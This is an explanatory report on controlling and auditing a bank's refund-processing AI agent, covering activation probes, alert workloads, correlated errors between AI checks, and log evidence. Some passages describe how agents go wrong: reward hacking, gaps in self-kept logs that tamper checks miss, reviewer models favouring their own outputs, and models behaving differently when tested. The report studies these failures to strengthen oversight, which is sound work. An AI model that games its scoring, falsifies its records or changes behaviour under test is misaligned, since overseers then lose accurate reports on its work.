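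Some researchers avoid this weakness by looking inside the agent's model. A model computes large sets of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. A small program called a probe can learn which patterns in the activations accompany risky situations. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on artificial examples to detect conversations that might lead to significant harm. The probes also worked on varied real-world data, and performed about as well as medium-sized AI monitors with roughly a millionth of the computation. Checking every refund would therefore take little computing power. But a probe that detects high stakes does not necessarily detect wrong decisions, which the bank needs to find.

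Internal signals can also be ambiguous. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (Wilhelm, 2026) studied activations associated with reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. These activations revealed an underlying tendency, but judging when it would lead to a risky action also required considering the decision the agent faced and how uncertain the model was. A monitor that raised an alert at every sign of the tendency would produce many false alarms.

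*Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* (Mannix, 2026) describes a research system that "reads the mind" of agents and is meant to flag risky actions before they happen. Such a warning would be most valuable for actions that take effect immediately, such as the nine-second deletion at PocketOS, provided it blocks the action automatically. However, a bank usually has to run a model on its own computers to read the model's internal activations, because suppliers of commercial models generally give customers only the text.

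Until a bank has tested such a monitor on its own agent, it should treat it only as a supplement to hard limits.

### What 630 alerts a day cost

When bad refunds are rare, even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms. At one bad refund in 1,000, the agent makes about 58 a day. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones:

- **Correct alerts:** 57.6 × 95% = about 55
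- **False alerts:** 57,542 × 1% = about 575
- **Total:** about 630 alerts, of which about 9% are real

Reading the alerts at ten minutes each takes 105 hours a day, or 13 people working eight hours each. With 35-hour weeks, the bank needs 21 staff to cover all seven days. Staff spend nearly two hours finding each bad refund of £120, and the bank keeps the money only if the payment system is still holding it. Recovering single refunds hardly justifies that expense. The alerts are more valuable as early evidence of a fault that affects many claims.

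The total number of alerts is a poor guide to such a fault. If bad refunds rose tenfold, to one in a hundred, the monitor would raise about 1,117 alerts, less than twice as many as before, but the share of alerts that were real would rise from 9% to 49%. The risk officer should therefore set a threshold on confirmed alerts, which requires staff to read at least some alerts promptly.

There are several ways to cut the work. The figures below assume that:

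- a stricter setting catches 80% of bad refunds and wrongly flags 0.2% of good ones;
- a second monitor, which rechecks the alerts, passes on 90% of the real ones and 20% of the false ones;
- one refund in five is above £200, and bad refunds are equally common at all values;
- staff who spend only four minutes on each alert dismiss one real alert in five.

| Method | Alerts read a day | Hours of reading a day | Bad refunds missed a day | What the bank gives up |
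|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read every alert for ten minutes | 630 | 105 | 3 | Staff time |
| Use a stricter setting | 161 | 27 | 12 | Faults that leave only faint signs |
| Add a second monitor | 164 | 27 | 8 | Cases that the second monitor wrongly clears |
| Monitor only refunds above £200 | 126 | 21 | 47 | Small refunds, which a fraudster can exploit |
| Read a random quarter of the alerts | 158 | 26 | 44 | Most individual errors |
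| Read every alert for four minutes | 630 | 42 | 14 | Careful checking |

The second monitor looks best in the table, but that depends on it making different mistakes from the first, which is unlikely if both run on the same model as the agent. The stricter setting misses about four more bad refunds a day but is simpler to run. A busy team is most likely to drift into reading faster, which encourages staff to accept the first plausible explanation, as Société Générale's did. Reading a random quarter of the alerts lets most errors through, but it gives the officer an unbiased estimate of how many alerts are real.

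Staff can save more time by grouping alerts that share a feature, such as the same shop or receipt layout, so that one person can deal with thirty similar cases together. This works well for common faults but doesn't help with isolated ones.

For the refund agent, the bank could reasonably choose the stricter setting with grouped alerts and continue the daily random sample of all refunds separately. The sample includes refunds that the monitor never flags, so the bank should not cancel it to free up resources for the monitor.

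All these figures depend on the monitor's accuracy, which the bank has to measure for itself. Reading refunds that the monitor did not flag is slow. At the original setting, it misses about three bad refunds a day among the nearly 57,000 it does not flag, so a 1% sample would find one roughly every five weeks. The risk function can learn more by running the monitor on a copy of the system with 200 claims it knows to be bad. If the monitor catches 190, its true detection rate for claims of that kind is probably between 91% and 97%. Risk staff should choose the test claims without telling the refunds team or the monitor's developers what they contain, and repeat the test with new claims whenever the agent or the monitor changes.

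## Preventing one error from passing all three lines

The risk function can measure how often its monitor fails by testing it with planted claims, but this test does not show whether the other lines' checks fail on the same refunds. Such shared failures become more likely as the second and third lines start to use AI too.

### Why the second and third lines use AI

The main argument for using AI in these lines is that it can check far more of an agent's work than people can. If a refund agent makes 58 bad refunds a day, an AI monitor that misses one in ten still catches about 52. Human reviewers who read a random 1% of refunds would catch about one bad refund every two days, even if they never made a mistake, because the other 99% would go unchecked. Reading every refund would take about 290 people, who would also make mistakes.

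Software can also review a claim before the payment system releases the money, and an auditor with an AI tool can examine all 21 million refunds in a year instead of a few hundred. Two of the oldest complaints about the human second line were that its staff had bonuses to protect and senior colleagues to please, and software has neither. A bank that kept AI out of the second and third lines would have to slow its agents down or leave most of their work unreviewed.

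*Agentic risk management could arrive ‘sooner than we think’* (Lipsky, 2026) reports from a risk management conference that the models are capable, but that banks do not yet have the platform and governance to run them safely.

A second or third check adds value only if it catches bad refunds that the other checks miss. The coverage argument is sound, but it is based on the number of bad refunds that a single check catches.

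### How one cause defeats several checks

A common-cause failure is one cause that makes several supposedly separate checks fail together. Suppose each line runs its own AI check on every refund. The refunds team has a second agent that reviews claims, the risk function has its monitor and the auditors have a testing tool. These could fail together for several reasons:

- **Model:** All three run on the same model and misread the same forged receipt.
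- **Supplier:** One company's update changes all three overnight, or its outage stops them.
- **Data:** All three read the text that a single program extracted from the receipt, so none of them can see that someone altered the image.
- **Instructions:** The bank gave all three the same refund policy, and the policy contains a mistake.

Buying three models from three companies does nothing about shared data or shared instructions.

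Reliability engineers use a simple formula for backup equipment that might fail together. Let p be the share of bad refunds that each check misses, and β the fraction of those misses that have a cause common to all three checks:

**Share that passes all three ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)³**

The first term covers misses with a shared cause, which get past all three checks. The second covers the remaining misses, which coincide only by chance. If each check misses 10% of the 58 bad refunds a day, the results are as follows.

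| β | Share that passes all three | Bad refunds that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | One every 17 days |
| 0.01 | 0.2% | One every 9 days |
| 0.1 | 1.1% | About four a week |
| 0.5 | 5% | About three a day |
| 1 | 10% | About six a day |

If even one miss in a hundred has a shared cause, twice as many errors get through as when the checks are fully independent. If half of all misses have a shared cause (β = 0.5), making the checks fully independent would cut the number of errors that get through by a factor of 50, while halving every check's miss rate would only halve it.

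Three bad refunds a day cost only about £350. The greater danger is a fraudster finding a receipt layout that passes all three checks and reusing it. At 576 such claims a day, or one refund in a hundred, the bank would lose about £69,000 a day and receive no alert.

The β of 0.5 is an assumption, and nobody has published a figure for refund checks. The formula also simplifies by assuming that the three checks are equally accurate and that any shared cause affects all of them. Still, research on AI models gives some idea of which values of β are realistic.

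### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found, among 130 models, that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

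Those models are now old, but newer ones show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each model was right 91–93% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the usual statistical measure, the three judges provided as much information as 1.4 independent ones.

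Using models from different companies did little to reduce shared errors. Among the six leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the average error correlation between models from different companies was 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three Google models. Leading models shared far fewer errors (0.07) with small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but the small models were right only about two thirds of the time.

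Larger panels of models also share errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong about 9% of the time. The panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and the comparable figure for human annotators was 5.8. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes barely helped. However, Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings.

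Using a different kind of software may not avoid correlated errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two specialised judging systems from different vendors and found that their errors were correlated. The data were not enough to determine whether the correlation came from shared training, overly literal reading or disagreement among the human raters.

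These results give rough values of β. For two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time, a correlation of 0.56 corresponds to a β of nearly 0.6. The value for three judges could be lower, because two may share a mistake that the third avoids. In Kohli's panel, the average judge was wrong on 325 items and all nine were wrong together on 51, which puts β at about 0.16. So 0.5 is a plausible guess for three strong models, though the studies measured general judgement, not the detection of forged receipts.

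### Models that prefer their own work

A related problem arises when one model reviews another's output. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. The effect was strongest for some models from the judge's own company. In one test by Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a more capable Llama model only 67%. Judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves even after the researchers allowed for accuracy, although this correlation does not prove that similarity causes the favouritism.

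Goel and colleagues note that earlier studies found models favour text they wrote themselves. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, for example, GPT-4 and two weaker models scored summaries of the same articles, some their own and some from other sources. GPT-4 is long out of date, and scoring summaries is very different from deciding refunds. But an AI model that reviews a disagreement between the refund agent and a clerk may side with the agent because it favours the agent's writing, particularly if the reviewer and the agent run on the same model.

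The risk function can reduce this risk simply by changing the order in which the monitor reads the file. The monitor first decides the claim from the customer's words and documents, and only then sees the agent's case note. This keeps a persuasive note from influencing the first decision, but it doesn't help if both models misread the same receipt.

### What each function knew at Wells Fargo

People can fail together too. Turner notes that Wells Fargo had a reputation for a robust risk culture at the time of its sales scandal. The bank's independent directors, whose lawyers conducted 100 interviews, found in their *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) that managers set sales goals they expected only half the regions to meet. Employees who feared for their jobs if they fell short opened accounts that customers had not asked for. Several control functions each saw part of the problem.

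| Function | What it knew | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Internal investigations | A 2004 report found that staff felt they could not meet their goals without cheating, and suggested reducing or dropping the goals | The report went to the chief auditor and others, but the directors found no evidence that anyone took it further |
| Human resources | It had records of dismissals, staff turnover and pay | Nobody combined them to measure the problem |
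| Legal | From about 2011, employment lawyers recognised sales pressure as a root cause | The department concentrated on the cost of lawsuits, which was small |
| Risk | The chief operational risk officer knew of about 1,000 dismissals a year | She considered the number low and the issue a matter for the business and other control functions |
| Internal audit | A July 2012 email warned of "a spike in egregious Sales Integrity matters" | Audit did not follow up, and one recipient assumed that the sender was doing so |

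The functions had different staff and training, but they all habitually deferred to the business. The bank's motto for its divisions was "run it like you own it". The chief risk officer could not order the retail bank to change anything, and executives who recognised the problem relied on the head of that division, Carrie Tolstedt, to fix it. Many of them also believed, well into 2015, that the practices did not harm customers.

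Audit rated the bank's detection of sales violations "Effective" in December 2013, partly because the bank was finding and dismissing the employees responsible. But the share of new accounts into which customers put more than a trivial sum had fallen from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, which suggested that many customers did not want the accounts.

The board got even less information. In May 2015 managers told its risk committee about 230 dismissals, although internal figures showed more than 1,200 dismissals and resignations in each of the two previous years. The directors learned of the total, about 5,300, only when the bank settled with the authorities in September 2016.

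The directors had reasons to put the blame on managers. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) calls the report nominally independent but "in-house", and notes that a shareholder advisory firm had recommended voting against all four directors who oversaw it. Tolstedt declined to be interviewed. The report's account of what the control functions knew is more reliable than its allocation of blame, because much of that account rests on emails and reports written at the time.

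With the refund agent, the same thing could happen without any sales pressure. Finance staff resolve mismatched records, the complaints team apologises to customers, risk staff confirm alerts and the technology department receives notices from the supplier. Each team can close its own cases correctly while the cause goes unfixed. The bank should have one person in the risk function combine all these cases every week, sort them by shop, receipt layout and model version, and investigate whatever recurs. This takes a few hours, but it works only if that person can demand an explanation from the owner.

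### Comparing the remedies

The table starts from the earlier example, in which each check misses 10% of bad refunds, half of those misses have a shared cause, and 2.9 bad refunds a day pass all three checks. It assumes that misses by an unrelated model or by fixed rules share no cause with misses by the existing checks.

| Remedy | Bad refunds that still pass each day | Main cost | What it leaves open |
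|---|---|---|---|
| Add a fourth check on the same model | 2.9 | More computing | Every miss with a shared cause |
| Replace one check with an unrelated model that misses a third of bad refunds | 1.0 | A second system to test and maintain, and more false alerts | Errors in shared data or instructions |
| Add fixed rules that catch 30% of bad refunds | 2.0 | Staff time to write and update the rules | Faults that nobody has written a rule for |
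| Have people review a random 1% of refunds | 2.9 | About 14 hours of reading a day | Nearly all isolated errors |
| Plant 200 bad claims | 2.9, but the bank can estimate the figure | About 33 hours, at ten minutes a claim | Faults that nobody thought to plant |

**A different model family.** A weak check that fails on different refunds from the other checks can prevent more losses than a strong one that repeats their mistakes. But if the weaker model flagged a third of the good refunds, it would raise over 19,000 false alerts a day. The bank would have to limit it to the most suspicious cases, and it would then miss more bad refunds. A strong model from another company avoids that problem, but Hossain and colleagues' evidence suggests it may share nearly as many errors with the other checks as a model from the same company would.

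**Fixed rules in ordinary code** can reject a receipt number that has appeared in an earlier claim, a purchase dated on a day when the shop was closed or a total that doesn't match the items. They cost almost nothing to run, and text on a receipt can't override them. Where possible, they should use data taken directly from the shop's or the card network's records, because rules that rely on the same extracted text as the models are affected by the same errors. Fraudsters will also learn the rules, so staff have to keep adding new ones.

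**Human review of a random sample.** The bank already has this check, but it would find an isolated refund that got past the other three only about once every five weeks. But if a fraudster sent 576 claims a day with a layout that no model recognised as forged, the sample would contain about six of them on the first day. Reviewers must read the original documents and reach their own decision before they see the software's conclusion, or the sample will have the same weakness as the checks it is supposed to test.

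The bank can measure how often all three lines miss the same error by planting false claims, running the same ones through all three checks, and recording each check's result for each claim. It needs these results because, even if each line reports that its check catches 90% of bad claims, the bank cannot tell whether all three miss the same 10%. Suppose the bank plants 200 false claims, each check misses 20, and ten get past all three. The share of each check's misses that all three have in common, β, is then about 10/20, or 0.5.

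With so few claims, the true share that passes all three lines could be anywhere from about 2% to 9%. If no claim gets past all three, the bank can be 95% confident only that the share is below about 1.5%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 claims, as in validation, and 500 hours of preparation.

The bank can detect failures that its checks share only by testing them on claims with known answers, not by measuring how often the checks agree. In one controlled test by Hossain and colleagues, a panel of judges failed together on certain items, and its votes looked more independent as its majority decisions became less reliable. Several people, including staff who investigate fraud, should write the test claims. The bank should not rely on the agent's own model to invent the forgeries, because the model may produce only the kinds it can also detect.

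The bank can start with the cheaper steps of listing what the three checks have in common, adding fixed rules and keeping the human sample. It can then use the planted claims to help decide whether to pay for an unrelated model. If only one of the 20 bad claims each check misses also gets past the other two, about one bad refund gets through every three days, and a second system is hard to justify. If ten do, the bank should replace one of the checks before spending money on making the existing ones more accurate.

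## Auditing an agent and the controls around it

Internal auditors traditionally visit once a year and test a small sample, which suits a team of clerks whose rules and habits change slowly. The refund agent makes 21 million refunds between visits, and its supplier may replace the model several times in that period. The auditors can keep their usual order of work, but they need larger samples and a rule for when their findings expire.

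### Fixing what is under audit

Nobody can check a statement like "the refund agent follows bank policy", because it doesn't specify which version of the agent, which policy or which refunds it covers. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) adapts conditions that professional auditors already apply before accepting a job. Before anyone examines the evidence, the auditors and the business agree on the policy and its version, the actions and dates covered, the records needed and who writes each one, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

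For the refund agent, the auditors might test the claim that, between 1 July and 30 September, a member of the refunds team approved every refund above £500 before the money left the bank, as version 4 of the agent's permissions requires. If they settled the wording only after finding that a team leader had released 40 refunds with one click, the owner could reply that the policy had always allowed batch approval.

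The auditors also have to establish the agent's exact configuration, including its model version, instructions, tools, data sources, payment limits and monitor settings. They should read these from the running system, because the bank's inventory may be wrong. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, warn that a software package can silently load fewer rules than its name and version number imply. The supplier's documentation may not supply the missing details. According to Zhao, draft guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, covers only datasets and models and leaves whole systems to future work, so it has no field for a bank's approval step.

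### Obtaining records and checking that they are complete

*Auditable Agents* (2026) lists five things an auditor must establish: the agent's actions, their context, whether they broke a rule, who is accountable for them, and how far to trust the evidence. An agent's own log can help with all but the last. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to record an agent's inputs, tool use, outcomes and reasoning, including the plans it rejected. Auditors need the bank's independent records, such as the payment ledger, to judge whether the log is reliable, and they should export those records themselves.

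Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence by who could still falsify it without detection.

| Grade | Evidence | Who could still falsify it unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account | The agent, or anyone who runs or hosts it |
| 1 | Unsigned logs kept by the provider | The operator, host or provider |
| 2 | Signed entries, with an outside party holding a fingerprint of the log | A provider that invents an entry before signing it |
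| 3 | Records made inside protected hardware that proves which code ran | Someone who breaks the hardware's protection |

An audit conclusion gets the grade of the weakest record it depends on. If the auditors use the settlement file to verify a payment but rely on the agent's note for the reason behind it, their conclusion about the reason is grade 0.

A log can pass every test for tampering and still have gaps. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and false entries in the log that an agent's own software kept. The log used a hash chain, in which each entry carries a fingerprint of the previous one so that later edits show. Checking the chain revealed none of the 28 faults, because the chain protects only what the software wrote. A log kept outside that software revealed all 28.

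Auditors can also lose records while copying them. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that fingerprinted documents at 3,413 public web addresses. It had to exclude 82 addresses because it might have read only part of the document, and at 74 of them the reading had stopped at exactly the tool's size limit. Those fingerprints were accurate, but they covered only the beginning of each document. An audit has the same problem if a spreadsheet export stops at a million rows. The auditors should therefore compare the number of refunds in their copy with the number in the ledger, and check the consecutive entry numbers for gaps.

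### How long to keep the logs

Under the EU AI Act, organisations that use high-risk AI systems must keep the automatically generated logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires financial institutions to keep these logs as part of their documentation under financial services law.

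The duty does not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that amendments in July 2026 postponed the Act's rules for listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Article 26* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same December 2027 date for this article, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market on 2 December 2027 generally comes under the rules only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Technical standards are also late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then.

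The refund agent is probably not high-risk under the Act. The European Commission's *Essential Services* lists credit scoring as high-risk but leaves out systems that handle complaints after a loan decision, and refunds for disputed payments seem closer to complaint handling. The bank needs the logs for longer than six months anyway, because otherwise auditors who arrived in January to review the previous year would find nothing from before July. Two years would cover a yearly audit and most disputes about its findings, although data protection law may require the bank to remove customer details sooner.

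### Tracing a refund from request to outcome

The auditors trace cases in both directions. They work back from each payment to the customer's complaint to see whether the bank should have paid. They also work forward from complaints, which lets them find claims that the agent refused or never answered.

Zhao illustrates the verdicts with an invented agent that emails documents for a firm whose policy requires a person's prior approval. For one email, the agent's chat window recorded a user clicking "confirm", but the separate system that issues approvals had no approval on file. If that system's log is complete, this email disproves the claim that a person approved every email. The firm had lost the approval log for the hour when another email was sent. The verdict for that email is "undecidable", because the approval may have existed, and the auditor reports the lost log as a separate failure.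 Zhao has not yet tested the method on a real agent.

Suppose the refund agent pays £740 and writes in the case note that a team leader approved it. The auditors check the payment system for a record that she released the payment. If she released £470 to that card, her approval does not cover the payment. If the system shows no release and its log is complete, the bank has broken its own rule, even if she remembers agreeing to the refund in a chat message.

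### How many refunds to test

If the agent makes one bad refund in 1,000, it makes about 21,000 a year, worth £2.5 million. The chance that a random sample includes at least one depends on the fault rate f and the sample size n:

**Chance of including a bad refund = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ**

With 25 refunds, the chance is 2.5%. For a 95% chance, the auditors need about 3,000. The last column below is based on an assumed ten minutes to trace each refund through all its records.

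| Refunds sampled | Fault in 1 of 100 | Fault in 1 of 1,000 | Fault in 1 of 10,000 | Hours of tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 22% | 2.5% | 0.2% | 4 |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% | 50 |
| 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 95% | 26% | 500 |
| 30,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 95% | 5,000 |

If the auditors sample 25 refunds and all are good, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 11% of all refunds are bad. That would still allow for some 6,500 bad refunds a day.

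Even a random sample of 3,000 refunds may miss a fault that appears only in unusual conditions. Suppose the card network fails for two hours, and the agent wrongly pays half of the 4,800 refunds it handles in that time. The bank loses £288,000. But the 2,400 errors are only one in 8,760 of the year's refunds, so the sample has a 29% chance of including at least one of them. A random sample of just five refunds from the outage would have a 97% chance of including an error.

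The auditors should therefore list conditions in which the agent might behave differently, such as outages, foreign currencies, public holidays and the first days after an update, and draw a separate sample from each. If they sample sixty refunds from one condition and all are good, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of refunds in that condition are bad. If there was no outage during the year, the auditors have to simulate one in a copy of the system, because they have no live refunds from an outage to sample.

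### When testing every refund helps

Carmichael (2026), in *Why ITAF 5 Matters*, argues that small samples give limited assurance when software can analyse every transaction. This is true for rules with exact answers. Software can check all 21 million refunds for duplicates, wrong cards and payments larger than the original purchase. If the auditors sort the exceptions by hour, they can immediately see a cluster like the one from the outage.

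When auditors must judge whether a receipt is genuine, audit software that runs on the agent's model may accept the same forgeries the agent did, no matter how many refunds it tests. Tests based on exact rules can also repeat a mistake. If the payment system recorded the wrong card as the original one, a test that uses the same field will pass every payment to that card, so the auditors should use the card network's file instead.

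Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated that an audit by a second agent would reveal only 5.9% of the faults the first agent missed, even among the kinds of fault the audit can detect. They assumed that 90% of the second agent's misses are shared with the first because both use the same model family, and that an internal team reports 60% of what it finds. The figure is based on assumptions, not measurements, but it is a good reason to have people read the samples that require judgement.

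### Planted errors, repeat runs and stop drills

A control can be documented without working. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, states that "An organizational chart is not an oversight control." The IAPP would look for a named reviewer with the power to decide, a trigger for stepping in, an escalation route and a record of what happened. Auditors can also check how long reviews took. Reading the day's 115 large refunds should take nearly three hours. If the payment system shows that staff released all of them within ten minutes, they spent an average of about five seconds on each.

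The auditors can plant 200 bad claims in live work without telling the refunds team or the risk function, and route any payments to cards the bank owns. If the board wants the controls together to stop at least 90% of such claims, the pass mark has to be higher than 180, because weaker controls could reach 180 by luck. Stopping 188 of the 200 gives 95% confidence that the true rate is above 90%. Controls that really stop 95% would still fail this test about one time in five.

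Repeat runs show whether the agent decides the same claim the same way each time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that inconsistent approvals erode users' trust and that varying sequences of actions complicate compliance audits. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that in repeated runs of 50 benchmark tasks, agents passed 24 at least once but only 12 of those every time. Scores on most tasks were nearly identical across runs, but scores on a minority varied widely, which an average over all tasks would have hidden.

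A fraudster can exploit such a swing by resubmitting a claim. If the agent approves a forgery 10% of the time, a single test run will probably show a refusal, but a fraudster who submits it ten times has a 65% chance of being paid. Thirty test runs have a 96% chance of exposing the fault. The auditors could take 100 forged and 100 genuine claims and run each 30 times on a copy of the system, which takes two and a half hours at the agent's normal speed. The agent should pass only if it gives mixed decisions on none of the forged claims and at most two of the genuine ones. The planted claims already test for forgeries that the agent always approves.

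Unannounced stop drills test the staff as well as the software. In a 2026 poll by ISACA, the international association for IT auditors, 56% of respondents did not know how fast they could shut down AI after a security incident. In a drill, the auditors can send alerts from a faulty copy of the agent to the real duty desk, with one person outside the team ready to end the exercise. If the owner has accepted a stopping time of 25 minutes, staff pass if they halt the copy within that time, it sends nothing out afterwards, and they can list the unfinished refunds. Several drills are necessary because a team that succeeds only half the time still has a 1 in 16 chance of passing four in a row.

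Models sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently, so good results on staged claims are weaker evidence than good results on live refunds.

### When a finding goes out of date

An audit finding applies to the version of the agent that the auditors tested. Suppose the supplier replaces the model every 13 weeks and the auditors need eight weeks to test the agent and write their report. If they start on the day of an update, the board gets the report five weeks before the supplier replaces the model they tested.

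A model update midway through the audit period also weakens the sample. If the new model ran for the last three of 13 weeks, only about 690 of 3,000 sampled refunds came from it. Even if all 690 are correct, the auditors can be 95% confident only that the new model makes fewer than one error in about 230 refunds, rather than fewer than one in 1,000.

Repeating the whole audit after every change would be wasteful, so the bank should agree in advance which changes require new tests.

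| Change | What the auditors repeat |
|---|---|
| A new model or version, including one the supplier installed without notice | The sample of decisions, the planted claims and the repeat runs |
| A new tool, login or data source | The permission tests, and traces of refunds that use it |
| New instructions or refund rules | A sample of the claims affected |
| A change to a limit, monitor or log | The tests of that control |
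| A new type of customer or claim | A separate sample of the new cases |
| A correction to the wording of customer messages | Nothing, but the bank records the change |

After a model update, the auditors can save time by running the old and new models on the same 10,000 saved claims. If the models disagree on 1% of them, someone has to read only 100 claims, which takes about 17 hours. The comparison will not reveal mistakes that both models make, so the auditors also need a new sample.

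### Periodic and continuous auditing

In continuous auditing, internal audit runs automated tests throughout the year. ISACA's *Innovating Audit for an Innovative World* argues that periodic, backward-looking audits cannot keep up with a changing digital environment. PwC's *The new internal audit* (2026) goes further and imagines AI agents that choose what to audit, gather the evidence and report possible findings to the head of audit. PwC sells such services, though it also advises firms to decide deliberately where to use human judgement.

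Frequent tests can limit the losses from a fault. A fault that begins at a random moment runs for six months on average before the next yearly audit. If it makes one refund in 1,000 wrong, about 10,500 bad refunds worth £1.26 million go out in that time. A daily test would find the fault after half a day on average, with about 29 bad refunds worth £3,500, but only if software can recognise the fault. Periodic audits are still necessary for work that software does badly, such as interviewing staff, reading evidence and asking whether the refund policy makes sense.

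Critics object that auditors who run live checks become part of the second line. A daily test can drift beyond the assurance and advice that the IIA's 2026 statement covers, and become a control that the business depends on. Auditors can check for this by asking what would change if they switched the test off. If the refunds team would have to slow the agent down, the test has become a control and the risk function should run it.

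To stay independent, the auditors should have read-only access and should not hold, release or cancel refunds. They report exceptions to the owner and the risk officer, who decide what to do, and later examine how well those two handled the exceptions. If management wants to run the test, the auditors hand it over, and someone who did not write it audits it from then on.

The objection still has some merit, because risk staff who know that audit tests every refund each night may check less carefully themselves. The auditors can watch for this by tracking the share of exceptions that the second line finds before they do, and should tell the board if that share falls.

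### What the professional bodies advise

The IIA's *Artificial Intelligence Auditing Framework* (2024) covers the governance, management and auditing of AI. It builds on the three lines model and aims for reasonable assurance rather than certainty. It includes a checklist, described as a quick start that each organisation should adapt. The IIA's *AI Framework Support Tools* adds questionnaires for members, including one that helps an audit committee judge whether the audit plan covers AI. IIA Belgium's *IIA AI Knowledge Center* (2026) described these tools as a recent addition in August.

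The IIA has also published Topical Requirements, which set minimum standards for auditing particular subjects, but the third, reported in January in its *CAE Bulletin* (2026), concerns organisational behaviour. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, *Advancing Standardized Artificial Intelligence Safeguards to Protect Canadians* (2026), the institute asked the government to issue a directive on the internal audit of AI across its departments.

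In February 2026 ISACA released the fifth edition of its IT Audit Framework, the first update since 2020. It adds guidance on auditing AI and extends to data analytics, continuous assurance and AI governance. ISACA also updated the accompanying guideline on audit sampling. Carmichael, who led the work, wants auditors to test how technology behaves in practice and to advise on AI projects before managers commit to them. Early advice can prevent expensive mistakes, but an auditor who helped design the refund agent's limits should not later declare them effective.

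### What an honest audit opinion could say

Ghanem and Al-Bander would let AI systems gather evidence, but a named person with the authority to withhold the audit opinion would have to sign it. They also want auditors who have measured both a tool's detection rate and its false alarm rate to publish the two together, because a tool that flags everything has a perfect detection rate.

For the three months from July to September, when the agent made about 5.3 million refunds on a single model version, the opinion might contain these findings:

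| Claim | Verdict | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Every refund went back to the original card | Supported | The auditors compared every payment with the card network's complete file |
| The refunds team approved every refund above £500 | Contradicted | A technology login released two of about 10,600 |
| Fewer than one refund in 1,000 broke the refund policy | Undecided | One of 3,000 sampled refunds was bad, so the true rate could be as high as 1.6 in 1,000 |
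| The agent opened only the files of customers with a claim | Undecided | Nine days of the access log are missing |

The board also needs to know which manager must fix each failure and by when, and which fixes are overdue. Barings' auditors reported Leeson's conflicting duties months before the bank collapsed, but management did not separate them.

The auditors would not have enough evidence to tell the board that the agent is safe. They cannot count forgeries that neither they nor their software recognised, or predict how the agent would behave in an outage that nobody has simulated. The approval records show that staff released the large refunds, but not that they understood the claims. If the supplier replaced the model on 1 October, the auditors should state at the top of their opinion that their findings on the agent's decisions concern a version the bank no longer uses.

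## Deciding whether three internal lines are enough

The refunds team, the risk officer and the internal auditors all work for the same bank, which is a shared weakness even if they all do their work well. The bank pays them, buys their software and supplies most of what they see. Some people think the three lines can cope with this if firms place them closer to the agent or redesign risk control altogether. Others want reviewers from outside the bank, either the supervisors and external auditors that banks already have or supervisors with their own AI tools.

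### Moving the lines into the agent's work

The most modest proposal keeps the three lines and changes where they operate. Serine (2026), in *Is the Three Lines Model Still Valid in the Agentic Era?*, complains that many firms have a policy, a review forum and perhaps an inventory, while the AI system is already in use in the business. She wants the first line to name the exact task, its boundary and the point where a person must decide. The second line should replace words such as "fairness" with numbers, including how much a system may drift before someone reviews it. Auditors should trace real cases and check whether the reviewer had enough context to disagree with the system.

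Most of the refund agent's controls already follow this pattern. The £500 threshold is a boundary, and four bad refunds in a daily sample trigger a hold. A bank can adopt controls like these without waiting for a regulator.

But Serine's main test is whether a person can stop, challenge or override the system at a given point in the process. Staff look at fewer than 2% of the agent's refunds, so for the rest the test only makes sense if the payment system, rather than a person, can stop the agent. She also says little about pressure from senior managers. A trigger built into the workflow wouldn't have helped at Wells Fargo if the head of the retail bank could have had it changed. Serine co-founded KLA Digital, which sells AI governance software, and her article gives no cases or measurements showing that firms that work this way have fewer failures.

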